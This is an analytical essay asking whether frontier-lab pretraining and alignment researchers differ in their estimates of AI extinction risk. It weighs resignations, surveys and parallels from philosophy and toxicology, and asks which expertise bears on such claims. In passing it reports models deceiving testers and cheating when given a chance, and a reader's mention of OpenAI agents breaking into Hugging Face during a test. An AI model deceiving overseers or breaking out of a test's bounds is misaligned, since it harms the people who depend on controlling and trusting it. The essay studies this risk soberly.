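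The comments are more informative than the count. Joseph wrote that AI models do more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this has significantly sped up its progress. He didn't know where this would stop, and he thought a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks and will at some point need more time. Clyde sounds at least as frightened as Perez, and much more frightened than Joseph, who also works on pretraining.

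### Employer against team

Coxon compared staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not compare teams within either company. In his resignation posts, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He did pretraining research at both companies. If he is right, a researcher's employer may predict their view of AI risk better than their team does.

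This is one man's impression, and he spent only four months at Anthropic. The Free Press Journal reports that he moved there because of its reputation for safety, so he may have found what he expected to find. He also arrived in 2026, when AI systems were much more capable than during most of his time at OpenAI, and people at both companies may have become more worried since he joined the industry.

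The letter gives his contrast some independent support. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's comparison of the number of signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The LinkedIn totals are rough and include recruiters and salespeople, but slightly wrong headcounts would not explain a threefold difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders also signed, which may have encouraged their staff to do so.

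### What individual employees have said

After Coxon resigned, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan reports that Marks was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. His claim is more useful than another personal estimate because it describes a whole workforce, but he gave no figures, and as a safety lead he may hear more from worried colleagues than from calm ones. If concern does rise with seniority, teams are harder to compare, because a pretraining team of new recruits could look less worried than an alignment team of veterans even if people of equal seniority in the two teams agreed.

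*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". His comment adds little information because it doesn't identify which parts he accepted or how likely he thinks extinction is.

The highest figure is from Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI. The Free Press Journal reports that he put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. It doesn't quote him, and the condition may be the newspaper's own. It attaches the same condition to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, but the sentence Nolan quotes from Hubinger doesn't include it. Without a direct quote from Williams, the 70% is weak evidence of what he thinks.

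Other safety researchers have given lower numbers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, interviewed current and former laboratory staff on video after Coxon left. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania, gives both estimates. Nanda's figure is a lower limit, so it doesn't contradict Irving's, but safety researchers haven't agreed on a single estimate.

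Some staff warn about AI risk without giving a number. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, agreed with Coxon and said thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been his "day job". Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes both.

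All the probabilities in these statements come from people who work on safety. Joseph and Clyde didn't give one in their comments, and Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade doesn't contain one either. Public remarks therefore don't allow a numerical comparison of the two specialties.

### Why public statements are a poor sample

Some laboratory staff have been unable to speak freely. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill, and South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they wanted protection from retaliation. In 2026, nearly a quarter of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" (267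 of 1,134) stayed anonymous, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. An employee who thinks the dangers of self-improving AI are nonsense may also prefer to keep quiet in a laboratory whose leaders often talk about them.

Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mainly had something to say, and safety staff were overrepresented. It had also published only 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania described the series. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

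Public statements can give a misleading picture of what each group believes. In an invented example, a company has 100 pretraining researchers and 100 alignment researchers, and half of each group puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%. A fifth of the worried alignment researchers say so in public, because the subject is their job and journalists call them, but only one in fifty of the worried pretraining researchers does. The public hears from ten alignment researchers and one pretraining researcher, and concludes that the alignment researchers are the worried ones, although the same share of each group is worried.

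Resignations are an even narrower sample, since a person who thinks the danger is slight won't resign over it. Lichtenberg's examples of earlier safety-motivated departures include Geoffrey Hinton from Google in 2023, Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, adds that several more safety staff had quit in the months before Coxon did. These departures don't show how many colleagues agreed and stayed. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduces the risk. A pretraining researcher who is just as frightened could less easily give that reason for staying, and might quit or change teams. In that case, current pretraining researchers would be less frightened on average than everyone who has ever done the work.

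The number of views a post gets also does not show how many colleagues share the opinion in it. Leike's resignation post had 6.1 million views, a small fraction of Coxon's total, but as Lichtenberg argues, a warning can spread because of timing or luck, whether or not it is true.

### The survey that would answer the question

A proper survey would start from a company's staff list, so that the researchers could invite everyone in the two teams, or a random selection, and know who hadn't replied. AIWI doesn't have such a list. To keep out impostors, it relies on how it recruits people and on questions about details that only an insider would know. This protects respondents, but nobody can calculate what share of each team has answered.

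An outside body should collect the answers, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and an employee might hesitate to tell either company that its product could kill everyone. Even without names, seniority and starting year may be enough to identify someone in a small team, so that body should publish results only for large groups.

Everyone should answer the same question, with the event and the date spelled out, such as "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, by the end of 2050?" Without a fixed question, we can't reliably compare Hubinger's figure for the next decade with Irving's estimate of roughly even odds.

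Finding out whether the work changes people's minds requires knowing what they thought before they joined. The best method is to survey new recruits before they start and every year afterward, linking each person's answers with a code that the employer never sees. Asking longtime staff to recall their earlier opinions is a poor substitute, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. The survey should also follow people who resign or change teams. Otherwise a team could seem to grow less worried because its most worried members had left.

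A comparison of pretraining and alignment researchers has to be made within one company, or at least adjust for employer. Suppose that 60% of researchers at Anthropic and 30% at OpenAI put the risk above 10%, whichever team they are in. A survey that ignores employer might include 80 alignment researchers from Anthropic and 20 from OpenAI, but 20 pretraining researchers from Anthropic and 80 from OpenAI. In that sample, 54% of alignment researchers and 36% of pretraining researchers would put the risk above 10%, and the whole 18-point gap would come from where they work.

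A moderate sample would be enough. Suppose 40% of pretraining staff and 60% of alignment staff would put the risk above 10%. By the usual standard, a test should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of the expected size. Let n be the number of replies from each team.

If the teams didn't differ, and half of each gave a risk above 10%, the gap between their results would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 0.707/√n. The test counts a gap as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 1.386/√n. With true shares of 40% and 60%, the measured gap varies around 0.20, with a standard error of √((0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n), or 0.693/√n. To pass the threshold 80% of the time, 0.20 must lie 0.842 of those standard errors above it:

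0.20 = 1.386/√n + 0.842 × 0.693/√n = 1.969/√n

So √n is about 9.85, and n is about 97 people per team, or 194 altogether.

If half of those invited reply, the researchers must invite 194 people from each team. At the response rate of the latest AI Impacts survey, about 10%, they would need to invite 970, which is probably more people than any company has working on pretraining. These figures assume very large teams. Smaller teams need fewer replies because each reply covers more of the team. In teams of 150, about 60 randomly chosen replies from each would be enough. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more replies. If the true shares were 45% and 55%, the researchers would need 392 replies from each very large team, or about 109 from each team of 150, which is nearly three quarters of the team.

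## Why field and opinion might go together

Suppose someone runs this survey and finds that alignment staff are 20 percentage points more likely than pretraining staff to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The gap would have at least four possible explanations, and all of them could be partly true.

People may choose a field because of views they already hold. A student who finds the idea of runaway AI frightening has a reason to apply for alignment jobs that her unworried classmate doesn't. Views also affect who leaves, since an alignment researcher who decides the danger is imaginary will probably look for other work.

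Researchers' opinions may depend on what they learn from their work. Someone who spends two years testing models for deception finds out how often the models deceive. This learning doesn't have to make alignment researchers more worried, because the results could also be reassuring, for instance if a worrying behaviour disappears after a simple change in training.

Researchers may have a financial or career interest in a particular view. A pretraining researcher with company shares would probably lose money if governments banned large training runs, and an alignment team gets its budget because somebody thinks models might be dangerous. These incentives can shape sincere beliefs, because people check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion. They can also change what people say without changing what they think.

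Colleagues may influence one another. Lichtenberg describes the information cascade, in which people copy the group instead of relying on their own judgment because so many others seem to agree. At a team lunch, three people might put the risk at 20%. A fourth, whose own guess was 5%, might reasonably suspect that they know something and say 15%. The fifth person would then hear four high estimates, although the fourth was mostly based on the first three. The high estimates could still be right.

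The four explanations predict different things about who holds which opinion, and when.

| Explanation | People who switch fields | Newcomers | Long-serving staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Held the new field's view before they moved | Differ from recruits to other fields on the first day | Much like newcomers, unless dissenters leave |
| Learning | Change their minds after moving, as they do the work | Start out like recruits to other fields | Differ most, and keep their views if they leave |
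| Incentives | Change when their pay or prospects change | Shift soon after taking the job | Differ most where they have most to lose, and drift back after leaving |
| Peer influence | Drift towards the new team's view, whatever the work is | Start out varied and converge | Resemble their own colleagues more than people with the same job elsewhere |

If alignment recruits are already more worried on their first day, neither the job nor their new colleagues can have caused it. But their worry may come from what they learned earlier, because many people study a subject before they apply for a job in it. In a survey of new recruits, an engineer who read the research on deceptive models, found it convincing and then moved to alignment would look like a case of selection, even though evidence changed her mind.

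### How large a gap selection can produce

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers are worried about catastrophe, and that 20% of the worried and 2% of the rest go into alignment. Alignment would then have 40 worried researchers and 16 unworried ones, so 71% would be worried, compared with 160 of the 944 researchers (17%) outside alignment. Career choice alone would produce this gap of more than 50 percentage points, even if nobody learned anything about the risk from working in their field.

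The odds that a researcher is worried are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Worried people enter alignment at ten times the rate of the others, so the odds within alignment are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, meaning 71% of alignment researchers are worried. If they entered at only three times the rate, the odds would be 0.75 and the share 43%, still more than double the share outside alignment. A fairly mild preference for working on what worries you can therefore produce a large difference between fields.

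If 56 people instead joined alignment at random, about 11 would be worried at the start. If the work then convinced 29 of the other 45, 40 of the 56 would be worried, as before. Outside alignment, 189 of 944 would be worried, or 20% instead of 17%. To tell the two histories apart, a survey would have to detect that three-point difference, and we would have to know that exactly 20% of all researchers were worried to begin with. Nobody knows what the starting share was.

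Comparing newcomers with long-serving staff may not solve this problem, because worried and unworried people can leave at different rates. If 5% of the 40 worried people who chose alignment and 20% of the 16 unworried ones leave each year, about 31 worried and 5 unworried people remain after five years. The share of worried researchers rises from 71% to 86%, which could be mistaken for evidence that the work persuaded people, even though nobody in this example changed their mind.

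In this example, 160 of the 200 worried researchers work outside alignment, because alignment is a small field. Even if worried researchers are much more likely to choose alignment, most of them still work in other fields, so a frightened pretraining researcher needs no special explanation. Coxon had read Bostrom's book at school and went into pretraining anyway.

### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy has a well-documented gap in opinion between specialists and philosophers in other subfields. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited (23%), of whom 18.9% accepted or leaned towards theism. Among respondents who specialised in philosophy of religion, the figure was 69.5%, according to the essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*.

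De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, lists three earlier surveys that found a similar gap. In them, between 60% and 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, against 12% to 24% of other philosophers. One possible explanation is that studying the arguments for God's existence persuades people. De Cruz tested this by asking philosophers of religion open questions about their own histories. She recruited them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and two graduate students sorted the answers of the 139 who finished or nearly finished the questionnaire.

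When asked why they had entered the field, 44% of respondents mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience. A third mentioned philosophical interest, and only 7% mentioned a wish to spread or defend a view. When asked whether their beliefs had changed, 17 people (12%) described moving from religious belief to nonbelief or agnosticism, and 13 (9%) described the opposite change. Others had kept their position but held it less dogmatically or with better arguments.

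We can roughly reconstruct what these people originally believed from De Cruz's counts. Her sample has 85 theists, 11 of whom used to be atheists or agnostics, and 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 of whom used to be believers. Reversing these changes gives 86 believers and 32 nonbelievers, so 73% of the group began as believers and 72% are theists now. The whole surplus of theists existed before anyone changed their view, as selection predicts.

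Data like these are easy to misread. Of the 86 people who started out as believers, 12 (14%) lost their faith, while 11 of the 32 who started out as nonbelievers (34%) acquired one. Yet more than a third of the current atheists and agnostics are former believers, and only 13% of the current theists are former nonbelievers, which makes it look as though the field turns people into atheists. The percentages differ in this way because far more people started out as believers, so even a small share of them makes up a large part of the current nonbelievers.

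These accounts rely on memory, and De Cruz notes that many of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before any career in the field. She also couldn't ask people who had left, so if philosophers who stop believing tend to move to another specialty, her sample would miss some of them. Even so, a lot of people would have to be missing for training to have produced the majority.

About a fifth of the 118 changed sides, so selection doesn't fully explain the link even here. What they learned may also have depended on what they believed when they arrived. De Cruz cites research which found that theists in the field rate arguments for God's existence more highly, and that atheists do the same for arguments against it. Two people could then do the same work for 20 years and each become more confident of what they first thought. In *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion* (2013),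 Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols describe a field in which everyone expects this, and editors invite theists and nontheists to contribute to a collection assuming they know which side each will take. They offer this as something their readers will recognise, and don't try to prove it.

Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took part in both 2009 and 2020. Within this group, support for most positions changed by less than two points, and the largest shift was 5.9 points. They take this as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. But these are net figures, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, as in De Cruz's sample, where 23 people switched sides but the total changed by only one.

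Between Bourget and Chalmers's two surveys of philosophers, opinion in whole departments sometimes moved differently from opinion among the individuals who answered both. They attribute much of this difference to younger philosophers who hadn't taken the first survey. A profession's average opinion can therefore shift because new people join it. AI research has grown fast enough that a rise in average worry may partly reflect new researchers joining the field, rather than existing ones changing their minds.

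Religion may be an extreme case, because people often have a view about God long before they study philosophy. According to a comment on the survey's website, PhilPapers (2009), the next biggest differences between specialists and the profession as a whole, after theism, were in fields like decision theory. Decision theorists were more likely to favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem (a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a reliable predictor has already filled them). Few people have a firm view on Newcomb's problem before they study it, so learning or the influence of teachers is a more natural explanation for that gap, although selection could still contribute.

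Teachers can influence students' views even when the available arguments are the same. De Cruz retells the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that, among graduate students of his generation, most at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is, while most at Harvard rejected it. The Oxford students probably had no evidence that the Harvard students lacked, and few can have chosen a university for its stance on this question. The most likely cause is therefore the people around them.

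People are probably more likely to have a view on AI risk before they choose a field than to have one on Newcomb's problem, but less likely than to have one on God. Some are already frightened of AI when they enter the field, while others seem not to have thought much about the risk before they started work.

### Scientists who judge other hazards

Studies of environmental risk are a closer match to AI because the scientists in them judge a physical danger and many work for companies that profit from it.

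*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other risks. Life scientists saw greater danger in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. A difference in knowledge could explain the first finding, since a biologist knows more about what radiation does to a body and an engineer knows more about whether the container will leak. Knowing about radiation doesn't account for the other two, which look more like a difference in general outlook that people could have brought with them into biology or acquired there.

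Barke and Jenkins-Smith also found that scientists' views of nuclear risk varied with their employer, whatever their field. Scientists at universities and in state or local government rated the risks higher than did those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories.

The employer's role is easier to see among toxicologists, because they share a discipline. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the public about chemicals. Toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did. Toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people, a question close to the foundation of their work. When the basic evidence leaves this much room for judgment,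 an employer, a salary or a prior attitude can have more influence. The study can't show which of these explains the difference. An industry toxicologist might have come to think chemicals safe after years of company tests, or might have taken the job because she already thought so.

For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007), Valborg Kvakkestad and colleagues interviewed 62 scientists about planting genetically modified crops in the open. They used Q-methodology, in which each person sorts statements by how strongly they agree with them and researchers then look for people who sorted them similarly. Two outlooks covered 92% of the sample. One was moderately negative and emphasised how much is unknown, while the other was positive and held that these crops pose no special risks. None of the ecologists held the positive view, but all of the industry scientists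 did.

Discipline and employer both appear to have strong effects, but the two overlap. If every industry scientist held the positive view and no ecologist did, then no ecologist in the sample worked in the industry, so we can't know whether a company ecologist would have sided with her discipline or her employer. Kvakkestad and colleagues also found that scientists' outlook was associated with the source of their research funding, but a company may prefer to fund scientists who already like its product.

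All three studies questioned people only once, so they can't establish that discipline or employer causes opinions about risk. They do make it very plausible that both are correlated with those opinions, in AI as elsewhere.

### What one evening changed

Nobody appears to have measured AI researchers' opinions before and after they entered a field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* made a much smaller before-and-after comparison, of a Harvard audience in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin wrote the study together, so Soares was helping to assess the effect of his own talk.

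About 180 people came, and 89 answered the questions both before and after. The event raised their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Before Soares spoke, their average was already about 34 points above the 16.2% average of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, probably mostly because of who chose to come.

A second comparison, this time with identical wording, points the same way. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed. Two years of AI progress may have raised concern at Harvard, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but it would be surprising if those two things explained the whole difference.

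The event did change some minds. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range of probabilities and 6 to a lower one. People newer to the subject were more likely to raise their estimate. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised their estimate, one lowered it, and the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

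We would expect roughly this if people were learning from the arguments, since those who already know them have less to learn. We would also expect it if people without firm opinions felt social pressure in a room full of worried people who had just listened to a persuasive author. Confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, but people who give in to a crowd can also feel surer of themselves.

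Before the event, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as people who didn't, which counts against the idea that studying AI risk steadily makes people more worried. But novices who attend a talk about extinction aren't typical of novices in general. If uninformed people come only when they are already frightened, and informed people come for all sorts of reasons, knowledge and worry could be unrelated in the audience even if they are linked among people in general.

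The undergraduate survey has a similar problem. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) had usable answers from 273 students, 98 of whom had taken a computer science class on AI. Those 98 were more likely to agree that extinction risk should be a global priority. A difference that large would arise by chance in only about one in 200 surveys. The class may have taught them something that worried them, or the students who already took AI seriously may have been the ones who took it. Asking the same question in the first and last weeks of term would have helped to separate these explanations.

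Harvard students who had taken a computer science class on AI tended to be more concerned about AI, even though an ordinary class of this kind is closer to capabilities research than to alignment. Whatever the reason, this result counts against the assumption that technical training in AI makes people complacent.

### Whether laboratory culture distorts judgment

After Coxon's resignation, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that living in the culture of the frontier laboratories will distort anybody's understanding of technical progress. He called many of their staff out of touch, especially at Anthropic, and wrote that he and his friends elsewhere commonly agree that people at the laboratories "operate with a religious energy". He doesn't blame the individuals, and he considers Coxon sincere.

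This is the peer-influence explanation applied to a whole company. If Lambert is right, a shared culture should make pretraining and alignment staff at the same laboratory more alike in their views. He thinks the distortion is greatest in insiders' expectations of self-improving AI. He expects much smaller gains than they do, because people will still have to make many of the decisions and models remain weak at intuition and creativity.

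His evidence is his own conversations and those of his friends, and friends who work outside the laboratories can also talk one another into things. More fundamentally, when an insider says something that sounds strange, an outsider can't easily tell whether the insider has lost touch or has seen results that aren't public yet, since either would make laboratory staff sound unlike everyone else.

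Lambert himself gives what may be the best argument against his claim. He concedes that many of these researchers bet on AI progress before almost anyone else, and that they have repeatedly been right and more accurate than he would have been. He is correct that this doesn't guarantee that their next forecast will be right. But if the culture distorts people's understanding of technical progress, it should have made their forecasts worse, and by his own account they were unusually good. He could answer that the early believers built the laboratories because they had been right, and that the religious energy came later.

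A reader who replied to the post disputed its conclusions without discussing culture. The reader cited the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, as evidence that developers can lose control of AI that doesn't yet improve itself. The reader also guessed that the real disagreement with Lambert was about how capable future systems will become. If so, laboratory culture could at most explain why some people hold one of the two views, and wouldn't help to decide which is correct.

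One way to test Lambert's claim would be to follow people after they leave. If the surroundings create the worry, it should fade once someone has spent a year or two elsewhere. Alex Turner still agreed with Coxon roughly three months after leaving Google DeepMind, but that is a short time, and former employees who have stopped worrying have little reason to announce it.

### Telling the explanations apart in AI

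Existing surveys of AI researchers report what groups thought at one time, but not how the same people's opinions changed. The greater worry that Field found among his seven safety researchers is therefore compatible with all four explanations. Selection almost certainly explains some of the gap, since most of the seven came from a safety fellowship, but his data don't show whether it explains a fifth of the gap or nearly all of it.

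Selection may also have lowered the figure for everyone else. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that religious students avoid philosophy because they expect it to be hostile to them, which would make the whole profession less religious than the arguments alone would. The essay gives no data for this, but the same thing could easily happen in AI. A gifted programmer who expects AI to end in disaster may decide not to work on it, and she would be missing from every survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares also mention this possibility.

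The effect of incentives on opinion is difficult to test unless someone says in advance which opinion they favor. Hundreds of Anthropic staff signed the July letter, which counts against the simple prediction that employees with shares will play down the danger. But Anthropic's leaders signed too, so voicing concern may help an employee's career there. If incentives could explain both silence and alarm, neither is evidence that incentives shape opinion. Coxon's case is clearer, at least regarding Anthropic's money, because he left before his shares vested.

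Learning and peer influence are the hardest pair to separate, because people learn much of their work from colleagues. Cohen's story about Oxford and Harvard suggests comparing people who do the same work in different places. Coxon's impression that OpenAI's staff take the stakes less seriously than Anthropic's is roughly such a comparison. If pretraining researchers at both companies see similar results and still disagree about the danger, their work can't explain the disagreement. Selection still could, though, because they also chose their employers.

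Random assignment would remove that doubt. Some recruits, such as the residents OpenAI takes from outside AI, could probably do several jobs. A company could assign willing recruits to pretraining or alignment at random and ask for their estimates of AI risk on the first day and again a year later. If the two groups then differed by more than chance would explain, the cause would have to be something that happened after they joined.

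## Which expertise a claim about AI catastrophe calls for

Randomly assigning recruits to the two teams would show why the teams disagree, but not which is better placed to judge. People who use the argument from relevant expertise assume an answer in its second premise, which places the claim about extinction within alignment and outside pretraining. Whether they are right depends on what makes someone an expert and how many kinds of expert the claim calls for.

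### What makes someone an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert in a domain as someone who has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because most people may know very little about the domain, an expert must also know a substantial number of truths and be able to use them to answer new questions. A mechanic is an expert on engines in this sense if she can usually find the fault in an engine she has never seen. Goldman distinguishes expertise from a reputation for it, which someone can have without knowing much.

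Nobody can yet check beliefs about whether AI will cause extinction against the outcome. But the outcome depends on narrower questions on which people can check their beliefs, such as how a model behaves when it detects a test, or how a virus spreads. In a later paper also called *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann limits expertise to disciplines, sub-disciplines or very specific tasks, and points out that nobody can be an expert on everything. So someone who knows a great deal about one of these questions may be a novice on another.

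In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise by what the expert can do. Contributory expertise is the ability to do original work in a field, and interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners without doing that work. A physicist who designs a detector for gravitational waves has contributory expertise. Harry Collins spent years studying such physicists, and a review of the pair's later book in *American Scientist* calls him the prototype of the interactional expert, because he can talk about the subject in a way that passes for expertise but can't do the experiments or work through the mathematics.

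Collins and Evans also describe weaker kinds of knowledge. One is "beer-mat knowledge". *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their book, gives the example of someone who knows how a bishop moves but can't play chess. Someone who reads a field's papers knows more than this, but may not know which papers researchers in the field take seriously.

Someone can have the relevant expertise without a particular degree or job title. Collins and Evans re-examine a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the Chernobyl accident had contaminated the hills. The farmers had no scientific training, but they knew how their sheep grazed, which the government's scientists needed to know and didn't.

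### Splitting the claim into parts

One claim about AI catastrophe is that AI could kill everyone within a decade. For this to happen through AI that escapes human control, companies must build systems far more capable than today's. Those systems must pursue goals that their developers didn't intend, and they must have some physical way of killing everyone. Companies and governments must also fail to stop in time. Penn State's *Expert Judgments*, a page of course material on how to use expert opinion, recommends splitting a complex judgment into simpler ones and consulting experts from different domains.

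As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that companies will build such capable systems within ten years. If they do, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the systems will pursue unintended goals. If the systems pursue such goals, she gives a 30% chance that they could and would kill everyone unless somebody stopped them, and a 70% chance that nobody would stop them. Her probability of extinction by this path is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 5%.

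Halving any of these four numbers halves the answer, so they all matter equally, but some may be much more uncertain than others. If the evidence on capabilities leaves her anywhere between 40% and 80%, the total varies only from 3.4% to 6.7%. If she has so little idea how AI could physically kill everyone that her 30% could just as well be 3% or 60%, the total varies from 0.5% to 10%. In that case she would probably learn more from talking to a biologist than to either Coxon or Hubinger.

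(The calculation leaves out people who deliberately use AI to kill. An AI that faithfully helped a murderous group would be pursuing the goals of its users, so this danger depends less on alignment and more on who has access.)

### Capabilities and alignment

Pretraining researchers have relevant knowledge about how fast capabilities will grow. They train a series of small models, plot how prediction error falls as the models and their training data grow, and extend the curve to estimate how a much larger model will do. This method predicts the error itself fairly well but particular skills less well, because researchers can't tell from the error whether the model will be able to find a flaw in a bank's software.

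Pretraining researchers at AI companies also see unreleased models, and they see how much of their own work AI can do. The second observation is directly relevant to Coxon's fear of AI that improves itself. Nicholas Joseph gave a first-hand report of this kind when he commented on the July letter that models do more of his pretraining team's work every month. But an alignment researcher at the same company can usually try the same unreleased models, while a pretraining researcher at a university can't, so some of the advantage comes from the employer rather than the specialty. Knowing what next spring's model can do also isn't enough to predict what a model will do in ten years, because that depends on chips, electricity and investment too. An engineer at a chip factory or an economist may know more about those.

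Alignment researchers are best placed to judge whether developers can make such systems pursue the intended goals. They know which training methods change a model's behaviour, how often the change fails to last, and what models do when they have a chance to cheat. In his reply to Coxon, Marks wrote that developers have methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but nothing that can "robustly align" them. He added that the plan, so far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align the current ones. Marks heads a safety team at Anthropic and is writing about his own field, which is a good reason to take these claims seriously.

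Coxon has done some work in this area himself. The Free Press Journal credited him with interpretability research without naming it, but he is the third of six OpenAI authors of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the connections inside each model to be zero, so that there were fewer to trace. In the sparsest models, only about one connection in a thousand remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part the model didn't need for the task. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

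One task was to end quoted text with the same mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues found that one unit detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the text ends. To check such explanations, they switched off the few parts they had identified, and the model's performance collapsed. When they kept only those parts and fixed everything else at its average value, the model could still do the task.

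This is about as complete as anyone's understanding of a language model gets, and it took roughly a day of work for each of the three tasks they interpreted by hand. But they were explaining how a tiny model chooses a quotation mark. They reported difficulty scaling the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, and they thought such models were unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. Nobody can explain as fully why a frontier model deceives a tester. The best alignment experts know a lot about how current models behave but much less about why, and they have had no superintelligent system to study.

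Gao and colleagues had to pretrain their own models to make them understandable, so Coxon may have contributed mainly his skill at pretraining, and we can't tell from the author list how much of the interpretation he did. But he has helped produce original research in a branch of alignment, so he has at least a little contributory expertise there. He has therefore worked outside pretraining, which was in doubt earlier.

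### Physical routes and political decisions

Neither pretraining researchers nor alignment researchers have special training in how AI might physically kill people. A virologist knows what limits the spread of a disease, and a security specialist knows how an intruder might reach the controls of a power station and how the operators would regain them. These specialists understand today's obstacles well because they deal with them at work, but they are less reliable guides to what an attacker far cleverer than any human could do, since none of them has faced one.

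Coxon has said little about this. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he told CBS News that a very advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", and he raised concerns about AI systems connected to critical infrastructure and household utilities. A hostile system that controlled the electricity supply could do terrible damage, but that alone wouldn't kill everybody. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo imagines an AI that seizes the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone else out. He calls this "actually pretty catastrophic" but thinks people would probably regain control of the grid.

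Whether anyone would stop in time depends partly on what happens inside the companies, which employees know more about than outsiders do. Marks says companies continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing developers who would be less careful. A former employee can confirm or dispute that without knowing anything about alignment.

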